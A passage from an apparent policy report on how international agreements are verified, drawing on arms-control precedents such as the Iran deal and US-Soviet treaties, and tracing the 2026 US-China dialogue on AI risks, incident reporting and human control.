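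Wan and colleagues think politics explains the exceptions better than danger does. The US-Soviet treaties scored high because each side had the same reason and power to demand strict checks of the other. Agreements with many members had weaker verification even when the weapons were just as dangerous. If they are right, a transfer to an international body would probably get weaker verification than a deal between two rivals.

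The Iran deal does not fit this explanation well. It scored 48.8 although it was lopsided, with Iran accepting limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. It is also the agreement in the table that most resembles a control transfer, because one party gives something up and the others check. A receiver might get strict verification by offering the holder something valuable. The United States left the deal after three years, though, so such a bargain can be short-lived.

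For AI, Wan and colleagues recommend starting with reporting duties and checks triggered by particular events. They think deep access to systems and training data would be much harder to implement and justify. Starting with reporting and checks may be realistic for ordinary regulation, but a control transfer would require deep access.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China have not begun to negotiate about any of this. Their current dialogue on AI dates from the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement. The roadmap expects worries about access and verification to make the talks vulnerable.

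The first exchange under this dialogue took place in September, alongside trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The timing was awkward for Washington because Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, as Roytburg pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Xi then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Washington uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where Beijing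 uses "AI".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). None of this requires either country to prove anything to the other. It also goes less far than the agreement on declaring large training runs that Daley discusses.

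Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

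Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor their unwritten understanding on keeping humans involved in military decisions (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring it would be very hard, because inspectors would have to watch how another country's commanders make decisions.

English-language news coverage up to 4 December reported no separate November session of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may regard the summit as the exchange they had promised.

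Meanwhile the United States and China went on competing. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, and China objected. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to Reuters, they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce.
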